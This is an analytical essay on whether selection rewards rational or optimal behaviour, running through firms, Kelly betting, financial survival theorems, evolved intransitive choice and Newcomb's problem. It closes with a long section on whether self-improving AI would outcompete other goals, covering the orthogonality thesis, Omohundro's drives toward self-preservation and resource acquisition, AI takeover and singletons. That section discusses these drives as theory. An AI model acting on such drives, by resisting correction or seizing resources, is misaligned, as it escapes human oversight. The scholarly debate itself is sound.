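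A firm can even gain on its rivals by earning less. Suppose two firms sell spring water that costs them nothing, and the price in pounds is 12 minus the total number of barrels they sell. If each sells 4 barrels, the price is £4 and each earns £16, and neither could earn more by changing its own output. If one firm now sells 5 barrels, the price falls to £3, so that firm earns £15, which is £1 less than before, while its rival earns £12, which is £4 less. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful" and argues that when firms have market power, it can make profit maximisers less likely to survive than their rivals. This wouldn't work in a market with thousands of sellers, because one seller's extra barrel would hardly affect the price.

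*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance depends on skill and luck. If luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best results reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The paper also reports William Barnett's finding that large organisations, which have institutional protection from failure, tend to survive even when they are weak competitors, while small organisations without that protection have to be strong to last as long.

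Many economists still rely on the selection argument. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, describes it as an informal "crutch" for theories that assume optimisation, and Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observes that Winter's critique is less well known than Friedman's essay. Alchian's weaker claim survives these objections fairly well. Firms that lose money for long enough tend to disappear, and an economist can use that to predict how an industry will respond to higher wages, even if no manager responds deliberately. But the prediction requires only that some firms suit the new conditions better than others, not that any firm is close to the best possible.

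### A bet with good odds

Alchian had a deeper reason to avoid the phrase "maximise profit". When outcomes are uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and one action may have a higher average but a wider spread than another. Nobody can know in advance which action will earn more, so a decision-maker has to choose what to aim for. Aiming for the highest average, the obvious choice, can be a very poor way to stay in business.

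Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin toss that she wins 60% of the time. Each pound she stakes returns £1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything every time. After 20 bets, her expected wealth is 1.2^20, or about £38. But she has only a 1 in 27,000 chance of having about £1.05 million, and otherwise she has nothing.

If she stakes a fixed share f of her wealth instead, each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run she wins about 60% of her bets, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

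g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Her wealth then grows by about 2% a bet. John Kelly published the general rule in 1956, and gamblers and investors still use it. The results of four different stakes, starting from £1, are as follows:

| Share staked each time | Expected wealth after 100 bets | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
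|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7.24 | £4.50 |
| 20% | £50.50 | £7.49 |
| 40% | £2,200 | £0.78 |
| 100% | £83 million | £0 |

Someone who repeatedly stakes 40% of her wealth on a very favourable bet loses money if she wins the usual proportion of the time, although her expected wealth is more than forty times that of someone who stakes 20%. Given enough time, a gambler who stakes 20% will almost certainly be richer than one who stakes any other fixed share. If wealth determined who stayed in the game, gamblers who stake 20% would come to dominate it.

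The others may still have been rational. A woman who has £100, needs £200 by tonight and has time for only one bet should stake everything, because a smaller stake couldn't win enough. A cautious man may stake 10% because he minds large losses more than he values faster growth. Expected utility theory tells people to choose the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Even the gambler who always stakes everything is following this theory if he values each extra pound exactly as much as the last. Hardly anyone values money that way, but someone who did would make no error in taking each bet, even though he would almost certainly end up with nothing. The economist Paul Samuelson argued along these lines that investors have no general duty to maximise growth. Conversely, someone can do as well as Kelly for a bad reason, such as staking 20% because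 twenty is his lucky number.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found the same conflict in firms. In their model, which Blume and Easley describe, owners decide how much of the earnings to keep in the firm and how much to take as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps its reserves below some limit, and any firm with limited reserves will eventually have a run of losses that bankrupts it. A firm that hoarded its cash would last longer but serve its owners less well, so the dividend-maximising firm's failure is not evidence that its owners chose badly.

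### Which investors survive

In a financial market the odds depend on prices, which depend on what everyone else is buying. Friedman, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner expected investors with poor forecasts to lose money to investors with good ones, until the good forecasters had enough wealth to set the prices. Since the 1990s economists have proved several theorems about when this happens.

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, each trader has one rule for how much to save and another for dividing the savings among assets, each of which pays out in only one state of the world. If one trader's rules give her the highest expected growth in her share of total wealth, she eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if she were the only trader. Her share grows fastest if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings in proportion to the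 true probabilities. With the 60% coin, she puts 60p of every pound on heads and 40p on tails. At even odds she ends up with £1.20 or 80p, the same as if she had staked 20p on heads and kept the rest.

A perfectly rational trader could follow these rules if she had correct beliefs, cared enough about the future and valued money logarithmically (so that doubling her wealth is worth the same to her whatever she starts with). But Blume and Easley showed that an equally rational trader with a different attitude to risk may lose everything to rivals whose rules no rational trader would follow, even if she saves as much as they do.

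Later results support Friedman more. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, in a certain kind of economy, if some traders have correct expectations and all discount the future equally, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended this result in 2006. The result requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and an economy whose total resources stay within bounds. Attitudes to risk no longer affect survival in these models.

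In a fairly simple case, each period is like an independent toss of the same coin. Someone who is sure that heads comes up half the time thinks a future in which it comes up 60% of the time forever is practically impossible, so he sells his claims to consumption in that future and buys more in the futures he expects. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, he will have sold almost all his claims to consumption in the future that arrives.

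But this result also depends on equal patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor β, the weight someone gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. In the simplest version, with p for the true probabilities and q for those a trader believes in, the traders with the highest value of

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

survive, and the rest dwindle towards nothing. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. Suppose that Ann knows that the coin is biased and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob thinks it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.98. Ann has no error to pay for, so her total is ln 0.95, or −0.051. Bob's error costs him 0.020, the same 2% a bet that a gambler could earn by knowing about the bias. His total is still higher, at −0.040, so Bob survives and Ann doesn't. If his discount factor were 0.96 he would vanish instead.

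Ann is right about the coin, and she isn't obviously irrational for preferring to consume early. Her decline is also very slow. If both have logarithmic utility, Bob's wealth doubles relative to hers about once every 63 years on average, so we would learn little about who survives in the end from who is rich during one lifetime.

When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can disappear even if they are no less patient than anyone else. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Well-informed traders see that saving now earns a poor return, so they consume more and save less. This is their best response to those prices, but it drives them out of the market while the optimists survive.

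Overconfidence can also help. J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs, can come to dominate a market. The 60% coin shows one way that errors can help. Suppose that two investors are equally averse to risk, and rather more averse than Kelly's rule assumes (with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2). One knows the true odds and stakes 10% of her wealth. The other thinks he will win 70% of the time. This mistake offsets his caution, so he stakes 21%, very close to the stake that gives the fastest growth. After 500 bets, of which 60% win, he has about twelve times as much money as she does.

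Blume and Easley point out that De Long and his colleagues set prices from outside the model, which weakens their 1991 argument. If overconfident traders came to own most of a market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and better-informed traders might be able to exploit this. The theorems imply that they would do so in complete markets where traders are equally patient. So a trader's survival is good evidence of accurate beliefs only where these conditions roughly hold, and even there it is much weaker evidence that she served her own ends well.

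### Evolved choices that break the axioms

Expected utility theory rests on axioms that are supposed to describe coherent preferences. One of them is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (2007) that an animal whose choices maximize its fitness can still violate this axiom. This can happen when the options it has now will still be available later.

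A made-up case shows how. A bird needs at least three berries over two days to survive, and there are three kinds of bush:

- Bush A always gives one berry, and 20% of the time it gives two.
- Bush B gives two berries 90% of the time and otherwise none.
- Bush C gives three berries half the time and otherwise none.

Each bird has only two of the bushes nearby, and the same two on both days. On the second day it visits whichever bush then gives it the better chance. Its chances of survival depend on where it goes first:

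| Bushes nearby | First choice and chance of survival | First choice and chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 92% | B: 90% |
| B and C | B: 86% | C: 75% |
| A and C | A: 60% | C: 75% |

The birds most likely to survive start with A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. The cycle arises because the value of a bush today depends on what the bird could do tomorrow. If a bird with A and B nearby finds two berries at A on the first day, it can go back to A and be certain of surviving. If A and C are nearby, a bird that starts at C has time to try C again if the first try fails.

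Each of these birds is following the two-day plan that gives it the best chance of survival. Their choices look intransitive if we describe them as choices between bushes, but the plans' chances of survival are consistent. Someone who watched only the first day would call the birds irrational because he had left out part of the problem. A defender of the axioms can reasonably say that the birds satisfy them. But if we may always redescribe the options until the choices look consistent, we learn very little about survivors by finding that they are "rational".

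*Do We Expect Natural Selection to Produce Rational Behaviour?*, published by the same three biologists in the same year, discusses departures from rationality that may remain even after the behaviour is redescribed. Selection acts on rules of behaviour, and a rule that works well in the wild may work badly in a laboratory. For example, animals often divide their responses between two sources of food in proportion to the rewards they have had from each, even when a different division would bring them more food.

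The philosopher Samir Okasha examines a different sort of conflict in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), involving risks that many relatives share. Suppose that an insect breeds once and dies, laying its eggs on either low or high ground. Only eggs on low ground hatch in dry years, only eggs on high ground hatch in wet years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. An insect whose eggs hatch leaves four young, so each site gives an average of two. But a line of insects that always uses low ground dies out in the first wet year. In a large line whose members each choose as if by tossing a coin, about half succeed every year, and the line doubles.

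Selection therefore strongly favours the coin-tossers. Yet under expected utility theory, nobody should prefer a coin toss between two options to either option, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs. If the insects' utility is the number of young they leave, the winners violate the theory. The biologist Alan Grafen has suggested measuring an insect's success relative to the rest of the population in the same year. In a population of coin-tossers, low ground, high ground and the toss then all have equal value, and the violation disappears. But this measure changes what the insect is supposed to be maximising. An insect that wanted as many young as possible would have no reason to toss the coin, and its line would die out if its relatives all made the same choice.

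### "Why aren't you rich?"

Blume and Easley called their 2006 paper *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* Philosophers have long argued about whether the same taunt can settle what it is rational to do in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are shown a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what you will do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

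People who take one box receive an average of $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000), while people who take both receive an average of $11,000 ($1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. It evaluates an act by what the act would bring about, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it. It recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

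Arif Ahmed and Huw Price present the one-boxers' wealth as an argument against causal decision theory. It runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: One-boxers end up richer on average than two-boxers.

Premise 2: Everyone who faces the problem can see this in advance.

Conclusion: Causal decision theory recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.

The second premise makes this argument much stronger than an inference from a single winner's success. Alchian's travellers were lucky because nobody could have known beforehand which road to take, but here anyone can work out the averages before choosing. The choosers also all want money, so different aims can't explain why the two-boxers end up poorer.

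Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, takes a similar position in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He thinks that if your theory of rational choice leaves you envying the choice of people you call irrational, you should change the theory. He also answers the objection that the predictor is biased. The predictor rewards everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. We could learn nothing about rationality from a being that instead rewarded people for having a certain gene, or for choosing an option because it came last alphabetically but not if they chose it for another reason.

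David Lewis had given the classic reply for the two-boxers in 1981. Almost all of them had no million to turn down, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. Lewis wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued similarly in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting irrationality and rewards it richly, irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky can object that this begs the question by assuming that one-boxing is irrational. But Lewis needs to show only that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't prove them right, and it doesn't, because they would be just as rich if they were wrong.

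Sober's way of separating traits helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that people passed on their way of choosing to their children, and had children in proportion to their winnings. One-boxers would then multiply ninety times as fast as two-boxers. To find the cause, we would separate the choice from the prediction, much as Sober proposes separating the heart's noise from its pumping. A two-boxer whom the predictor mistook for a one-boxer would receive $1,001,000, while a one-boxer mistaken for a two-boxer would receive nothing. The prediction therefore determines who gets the million, and on this test there is selection for being the sort of person the predictor expects to take one box. A one-boxer can accept all this and reply that nobody facing the boxes can separate the choice from the prediction unless the predictor makes one of its rare mistakes.

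### Equal opportunities

Adam Bales and Ian Wells defend causal decision theory by questioning the comparison itself. Comparing people's wealth shows who chose better only if they had the same opportunities. An heir who burns half his fortune may still be richer than a careful woman who started with nothing. In Newcomb's problem, someone facing a full opaque box can leave with $1 million or $1,001,000, while someone facing an empty one can leave with nothing or $1,000. If 100 people of each kind choose, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 of each, the results are as follows:

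| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, nothing |
| Two-boxers | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000 each |

Within each column, the two-boxers do better by $1,000. They do worse overall because nearly all of them are in the column where there is little to win. Similarly, a hospital that treats the most serious cases may have more deaths than its neighbour even if it gives every kind of patient a better chance. A sensible patient would compare the hospitals' results for people with her own condition.

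The one-boxer answers that the patient knows her condition, or can find it out, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem knows which column she is in. Everyone has the same information and the same two options, which the one-boxer thinks is enough for equal opportunity. The two-boxer thinks the contents of the box matter too, because they limit what anyone can get by choosing. The winnings probably can't settle this disagreement. Someone comparing people will hold the contents fixed if she thinks we should judge acts by what they cause, but not if she thinks we should judge them as evidence.

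Wells has tried to use the same kind of argument against evidential decision theory. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) describes a different problem in which, Wells argues, followers of evidential decision theory end up poorer than followers of causal decision theory although both have the same opportunities. Ahmed replied in 2020 that Wells's example can be filled out in four ways, and that followers of evidential decision theory do at least as well in all of them. Both accept that it can count against a theory if its followers are foreseeably poorer when opportunities are equal. This principle is much stricter than the idea that whoever ends up rich must have chosen well, and hardly any comparison between actual firms or fortunes would meet its conditions.

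### Parfit's robber

Lewis's argument works only if someone could do well by being irrational. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that doesn't depend on a nearly infallible predictor. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe holding his gold. The man has called the police, but they are at least fifteen minutes away, and the robber threatens to start killing the man's children if he doesn't get the gold within five. Handing it over would be foolish, since the robber would probably kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. Refusing would be foolish too, because the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious.

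The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows it before the robber can stop him. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and begs him to go on. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber's best course is to run. The robber also has less reason to kill a witness who seems unable to remember the number of the robber's car. The man might hurt his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one they faced before.

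Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational, even though it saves his family. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Gauthier's view is fairly attractive when the disposition is to keep promises, because people who can be trusted to keep them get offers that others don't, but it is much less attractive here. A father who asks a robber to kill the children he loves is not responding to any reason he has, and his words don't become reasonable just because the robber's best response is to leave.

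In Parfit's story, the man was clear-headed when he chose to take the drug, so rationality did win. But the robber's retreat doesn't depend on that choice. If the man had taken the drug by accident, thinking it was cough medicine, the robber would have been just as helpless.

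## Whether self-improving intelligence outcompetes every other goal

Everyone who faces Newcomb's boxes wants money, so that dispute is only about how to get it. Competition may also favour some goals over others. A firm whose owner mostly wants time off will probably lose ground to one whose owner wants to expand. Nick Land makes a much bolder claim, that an intelligence working to improve itself will outcompete one that works towards anything else. Here we ask only whether his prediction is likely to be true, not whether we should welcome the result.

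### Which goals can go with intelligence

Land was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, stated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting what will happen and finding actions that achieve a goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is clever enough to take over the world to do it. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For instance, a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

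Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, distinguishes two forms. Under the weak form, for any goal a mind could work towards, some possible agent pursues it. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Under the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than the goal itself requires. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still eat and do research along the way. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do anything we could do for the money.

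One argument for the weak form is based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that no mind wants paperclips must hold for all of them. A commenter on the article objected that there are infinitely many integers too, yet none has two different prime factorisations. A better argument is that mathematicians can write formulas for idealised agents and insert whatever goal they like. But these agents need enormous or unlimited computing power, so, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion, they don't show whether an *efficient* agent could have any goal. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high.

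Land can accept the weak form, because a mind may be possible and still lose to other minds.

### From basic drives to a single goal

Land starts from the computer scientist Omohundro's (2008) argument that almost any AI would try to improve itself. A system that can foresee the results of its actions will look for changes to its own software or hardware that help it reach its goals, since such changes have lasting benefits. To find them, it will also try to understand itself. Self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources are basic drives too, because they help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose only goal was to win at chess would still have a use for more computers.

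Omohundro treats the drives as means to other ends, but Land holds that they are the only real purposes. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 post on Malcolm Pollack's blog, quotes Land's main reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that whatever we want for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. Pollack finds this plausible, since love, loyalty and a sense of justice probably helped social mammals spread their genes.

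Even if evolution turned some useful habits into love and others into a sense of justice, this gives Land little support. It would mean that means can grow into many different ends, and that an end need not keep serving the purpose it came from. A couple who adopt a child want the child to flourish, although this spreads none of their genes. Land still needs an argument about competition to show that only one goal would survive.

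The fullest recent version of that argument is by a pseudonymous writer, lumpenspace (2026), in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April. It grants that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that a paperclip maximiser is possible. It denies that competition is likely to leave such a machine in charge. The argument can be set out as follows:

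Premise 1: Agents that can improve themselves will compete, and the more effective ones will gain a larger share of resources.

Premise 2: Intelligence helps an agent in almost any environment, whereas a claw or a shell helps only in a few.

The third premise is that an agent's concepts change as it learns, and that an agent with a narrow goal has to keep using resources to translate that goal into its new concepts and protect it from revision.

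Premise 4: An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake pays less.

Premise 5: No winner can end the competition for good.

Conclusion: In the long run, agents that want intelligence for its own sake will outcompete agents with other final goals.

The essay's conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is left mostly unstated. The essay also claims a little less than Land does, describing a systematic advantage and calling the outcome a bet. That caution is wise, since most mutations with a 1% advantage disappear.

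### Wanting intelligence as a means

An agent can pursue intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. Arbital makes this point against people who expect a paperclip maximiser to neglect physics because it has no curiosity. If we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a machine at least as clever as we are can see it too, and will study electromagnetism.

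Suppose that two machines each start with one unit of resources, and that whatever they reinvest grows by 10% a year. One machine's goal is intelligence. The other's goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist in a hundred years' time, and it can turn each unit of resources into 1,000 paperclips at any time. It would get 1,000 paperclips by converting its resources at once, but about 13.8 million by reinvesting everything for a century first. It will therefore grow as fast as its rival for a hundred years. After that it stops growing and its rival passes it, but it has already achieved its goal. If its goal also required the paperclips to last, it would have to keep growing to protect them, and it might put off making any for a very long time.

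lumpenspace replies that this shows only that curiosity can appear in an agent's behaviour without being one of its final goals. It doesn't tell us which agents will do best after their ideas have changed many times. That is fair, but selection acts on what agents do. As with Fodor's frogs, which catch the same meals whether they are snapping at flies or at small black things, two machines that make the same investments will grow equally fast whatever they want. Land therefore has to identify something that the paperclip machine would do differently.

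The second machine might fall behind because its goal is impatient. If it uses 1% of its resources to make paperclips every year instead of waiting, after a century it will have only 37% as much as its rival. But this handicap applies to impatient goals in general, and many narrow goals are not impatient.

### The cost of keeping a goal

The third premise offers another difference. A paperclip is a piece of bent wire that holds sheets of paper together. If the machine learns that an electric charge can also hold paper together, it has to decide whether a charged sheet counts as a paperclip. It will face harder questions as its physics improves, because the most basic description of the world doesn't include paperclips. lumpenspace thinks that a machine that has to translate its goal in this way may lose to one that works directly with what its physics describes.

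Several readers of the essay doubted that the burden is heavy. One pointed out that physics students learn that solid objects are nothing like what they had imagined, but keep their tastes in art. lumpenspace asked in reply whether a college course makes anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The reader replied that if only a huge gain in intelligence disturbs goals, then the essay was wrong to say that the change in concepts disturbs them. Someone else said that people's goals may change a great deal when they stop believing in God. These examples seem compatible, because losing belief in God removes the object of a believer's goal, while learning what a painting is made of does not remove the painting. Paperclips seem more like paintings in this respect.

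The fourth premise is harder to defend. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake also has to keep a concept intact while everything else changes. It has to decide whether thinking faster, remembering more, running more copies of itself or proving deeper theorems makes it more intelligent, and choose between these whenever they conflict, much as its rival has to decide about the charged paper. "Intelligence" may be easier to translate than "paperclip", but lumpenspace gives no reason to think that translating it takes no effort.

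The third premise could be correct and still make little difference unless the contest is very long. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano gave a simple model in which two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. Luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of about two in either direction, so a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano added that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. If the race lasted for 100 such rounds, with fresh luck in each and the results multiplied together, the handicapped project would win about 30% of the time, and over 1,000 rounds about 5%. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the handicap, so we can't say how long the contest would have to be for it to matter.

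A machine might also give up its goal after thinking about where the goal came from. lumpenspace finds it contradictory to imagine a machine reflective enough to conquer the world that never notices its goal is an accident of its training. A critic answered that the machine would notice and not care. We know that evolution gave us our love for our children, and most of us still love them. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser has the same kind of reason to refuse any change that would lead to fewer paperclips. Land also replies that we should trust no value more than thinking itself, but that is an argument about what an intelligence ought to do, not what it would do.

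The Gandhi example shows why an agent would want to keep its goal, but not that it can. Christiano suggested one way it might fail. A mind may have many internal processes that need memory and computing time. Some of them may be better at getting these resources than at serving the mind's overall goal, and they will spread unless something stops them. An agent that only wanted to expand could save effort by letting its character shift with whatever spread best. This is probably the strongest support for the third premise, because it gives a mechanism. But the processes that took over would be the ones best at spreading, and these might not be especially intelligent. Christiano offered this as one of several possibilities. He also thought that if the orthogonality thesis fails, human values are more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

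### When thinking doesn't pay

Brains and computers use energy that an organism or machine could have used to grow. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an earlier forum essay, argues that a perfectly rational agent might not try to become more intelligent if finding and running the improvement took more resources than it was worth. Such an agent might do better to get better sensors, or to pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has.

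Suppose that an agent spends a share x of its resources on thinking, and that its yearly growth rate is

g(x) = 0.04 + 0.2x − 0.5x²

It grows by 4% a year without thinking at all. The second term is the benefit of thinking and the third is its cost, which rises faster. Growth is highest when x is 20%. Starting from one unit, the results are as follows:

| Share spent on thinking | Yearly growth | Size after 100 years |
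|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 51 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 211 |
| 20% | 6% | 339 |
| 40% | 4% | 51 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 4 |

An agent that spends 40% on thinking does no better than one that doesn't think. This is a serious problem for Land, because an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake has a motive to go past 20%, like a firm whose owner loves research and funds more of it than the business can afford. An agent that only wanted to grow would stop at 20% and win. So if competition does favour a single final goal, that goal seems more likely to be growth than intelligence.

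A critic in the discussion of the April essay made a similar argument. Thinking uses up usable energy, so selection works against unnecessary cleverness, and something fairly stupid can win. The critic agreed that greater intelligence has repeatedly opened up new sources of energy, but thought that these may run out one day. Simple machines that spread and consume as fast as possible might then take over. (Joe Carlsmith calls the corresponding values "locust-like".)

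One of the defenders' three replies was that intelligence also brings in energy, and that the species that thinks most has taken control of most of the energy on Earth. In the formula, a discovery that doubled the benefit of thinking would raise the best share from 20% to 40% and growth from 6% to 12% a year. If such discoveries kept coming, the heavy thinkers would be right to spend so much on thinking. But nobody knows whether they will. Human history is only one case, and in it people used intelligence as a means to other goals, since those who cleared the forests mostly wanted food, safety and status.

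Another reply was that competition takes place at several levels. Ants flourish on very little energy but can't do what humans can, and a fleet of simple probes with a bad military strategy might lose to a smaller force with some very intelligent members. This is a reasonable point, but it implies a mixture of clever and simple agents and gives no reason to expect intelligence to be everyone's final goal.

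lumpenspace also accused the critic of confusing intelligence with the amount of thinking. An intelligent agent can think longer when it needs to and doesn't do so when it would be pointless. That is a sensible way to use the word. But if "intelligent" means thinking exactly as much as pays, then the agent that spends 20% is the most intelligent in the table because it is the one that grows fastest. The claim that intelligence wins is then close to saying that the agents best at winning win, which has the same fault as "survival of the fittest" when fitness is just a count of offspring.

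Elsewhere in the discussion, one reader observed that ants are enormously successful because they are well suited to their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of small programs that quickly copy themselves and one another's tricks might outcompete very clever ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true, but it changes the measure of winning from number of individuals, where ants are far ahead of us, to control over the other species' future, where we are far ahead.

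### A winner who ends the contest

An agent with a narrow goal doesn't have to keep winning competitions if it wins once and then prevents anyone from challenging it. Bostrom calls a single agency that controls everything at the highest level a singleton. lumpenspace regards this as the strongest objection to the essay's argument. The reply is that a singleton would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage its territory and keep its descendants in line. In the discussion, lumpenspace compared it to Rome and the British Empire, which each dominated their world for a while and then broke up. On this view, a singleton would either keep becoming more intelligent or fall apart, and competition would resume among the pieces.

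The empires are not a close comparison. They had rivals beyond their borders, and their officials and soldiers had aims of their own. A singleton made of software might have neither problem, though it could develop the internal processes that Christiano describes. It might also face fewer surprises as it spread if, as one reader thought possible, the places it expanded into were much alike.

A ruler that always runs some risk of falling may still never fall. Suppose a singleton has a 1% chance of losing control in its first century. If the risk stays at 1% per century, the singleton has about an even chance of lasting 69 centuries, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if it halves the risk every century, the chance that it ever falls is only about 2%. So whether the fifth premise is true depends on how fast a ruler can reduce the risk, and the history of empires provides very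 little evidence about that.

Even if lumpenspace is right that a singleton has to keep getting smarter, it could do so to make paperclips, without valuing intelligence for its own sake. In the same way, a shopkeeper who has to study locks to stay in business may never come to care about them.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Some critics thought the essay had missed the point of the orthogonality thesis, which they said is about which minds someone could build with a deep enough understanding of intelligence. They said it was never meant to imply that all goals are equally likely to emerge from training or competition, an idea one of them called trivially false. lumpenspace had conceded that the machine is possible, and was attacking the further assumption that strange, narrow goals are a plausible result of the way we make AI. Another reader defended the essay by pointing to the strong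 form of the thesis, which goes beyond the claim that such minds can exist. The critic answered that the strong form is also about what someone could build.

The misunderstanding seems to be common. In an informal poll quoted by one participant, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that lumpenspace was attacking a view people actually hold.

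Arbital's wording partly supports each side. It describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs, not about what anyone would want to build. But it also says that the thesis would be in trouble if an agent had special difficulty keeping its goal. So if agents have special difficulty keeping a narrow goal, that is a direct objection to the strong form. The claim that competition favours certain goals is not a direct objection, because an agent can be easy to build and still have a goal that makes it use up its resources too early. Arbital's section on arguments from selection contains only a note about what to write.

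### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and what Taylor calls the "diagonality thesis", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The diagonality thesis is one way of making Land's position precise. Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but agents with different starting points needn't end up with the same ones.

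Taylor argues against full convergence on the grounds that standard theories of rational choice leave a lot open. They require preferences to be consistent, but countless sets of preferences meet that requirement. They also let an agent choose its starting probabilities for claims that no evidence could test.

Taylor argues against strong orthogonality on the grounds that real agents can't perform the calculations these theories call for. A simple agent will have messy and partly inconsistent preferences. As it becomes more intelligent, it will probably notice the inconsistencies and remove some, which will change its values. Taylor also thinks that changes in an agent's concepts affect its values, and knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into the agent's new concepts.

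Taylor also argues that we can't tell an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour. Suppose that one walker thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and minds getting wet 10 times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. A second thinks the chance is 1/3 and minds getting wet 20 times as much. For each of them, leaving the umbrella at home is on average 10 times as bad as taking it, so they make the same choice. If we can't separate an agent's values from its beliefs, and its beliefs change as it learns, it is hard to be sure that its values stay fixed. Taylor rightly considers this one of the weaker arguments, since we could learn more about the walkers by showing them both a weather forecast. If they came to agree about the chance of rain, their choices might differ, because one minds getting wet more than the other.

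lumpenspace accepts much of this but thinks that the changes have a direction, towards more intelligence. The essay's evidence comes from human beings. Evolution gave us an urge to explore the next valley and to win status, and we now map the radiation left over from the early universe and ruin our lives over chess. People have also built monasteries, campaigned for animals and invented birth control. Our goals have certainly broadened as our knowledge has grown, which is awkward for anyone who expects goals to stay exactly as they were. But they have spread out in many directions, and birth control makes us worse at the thing evolution selected us for. This looks more like Taylor's picture than Land's.

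Taylor guesses that values are only about three degrees away from fully diagonal, which is quite close to Land's position, but admits it is unclear what this number would measure. If Taylor is broadly right, the goals an intelligence starts with will still have some influence on the goals it ends up with, however much it learns.

### Results that would count against the claim

lumpenspace lists five findings that would weaken the argument:

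- Increasingly capable models keep exactly to the targets of their training while their concepts change.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherit, and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in machines.
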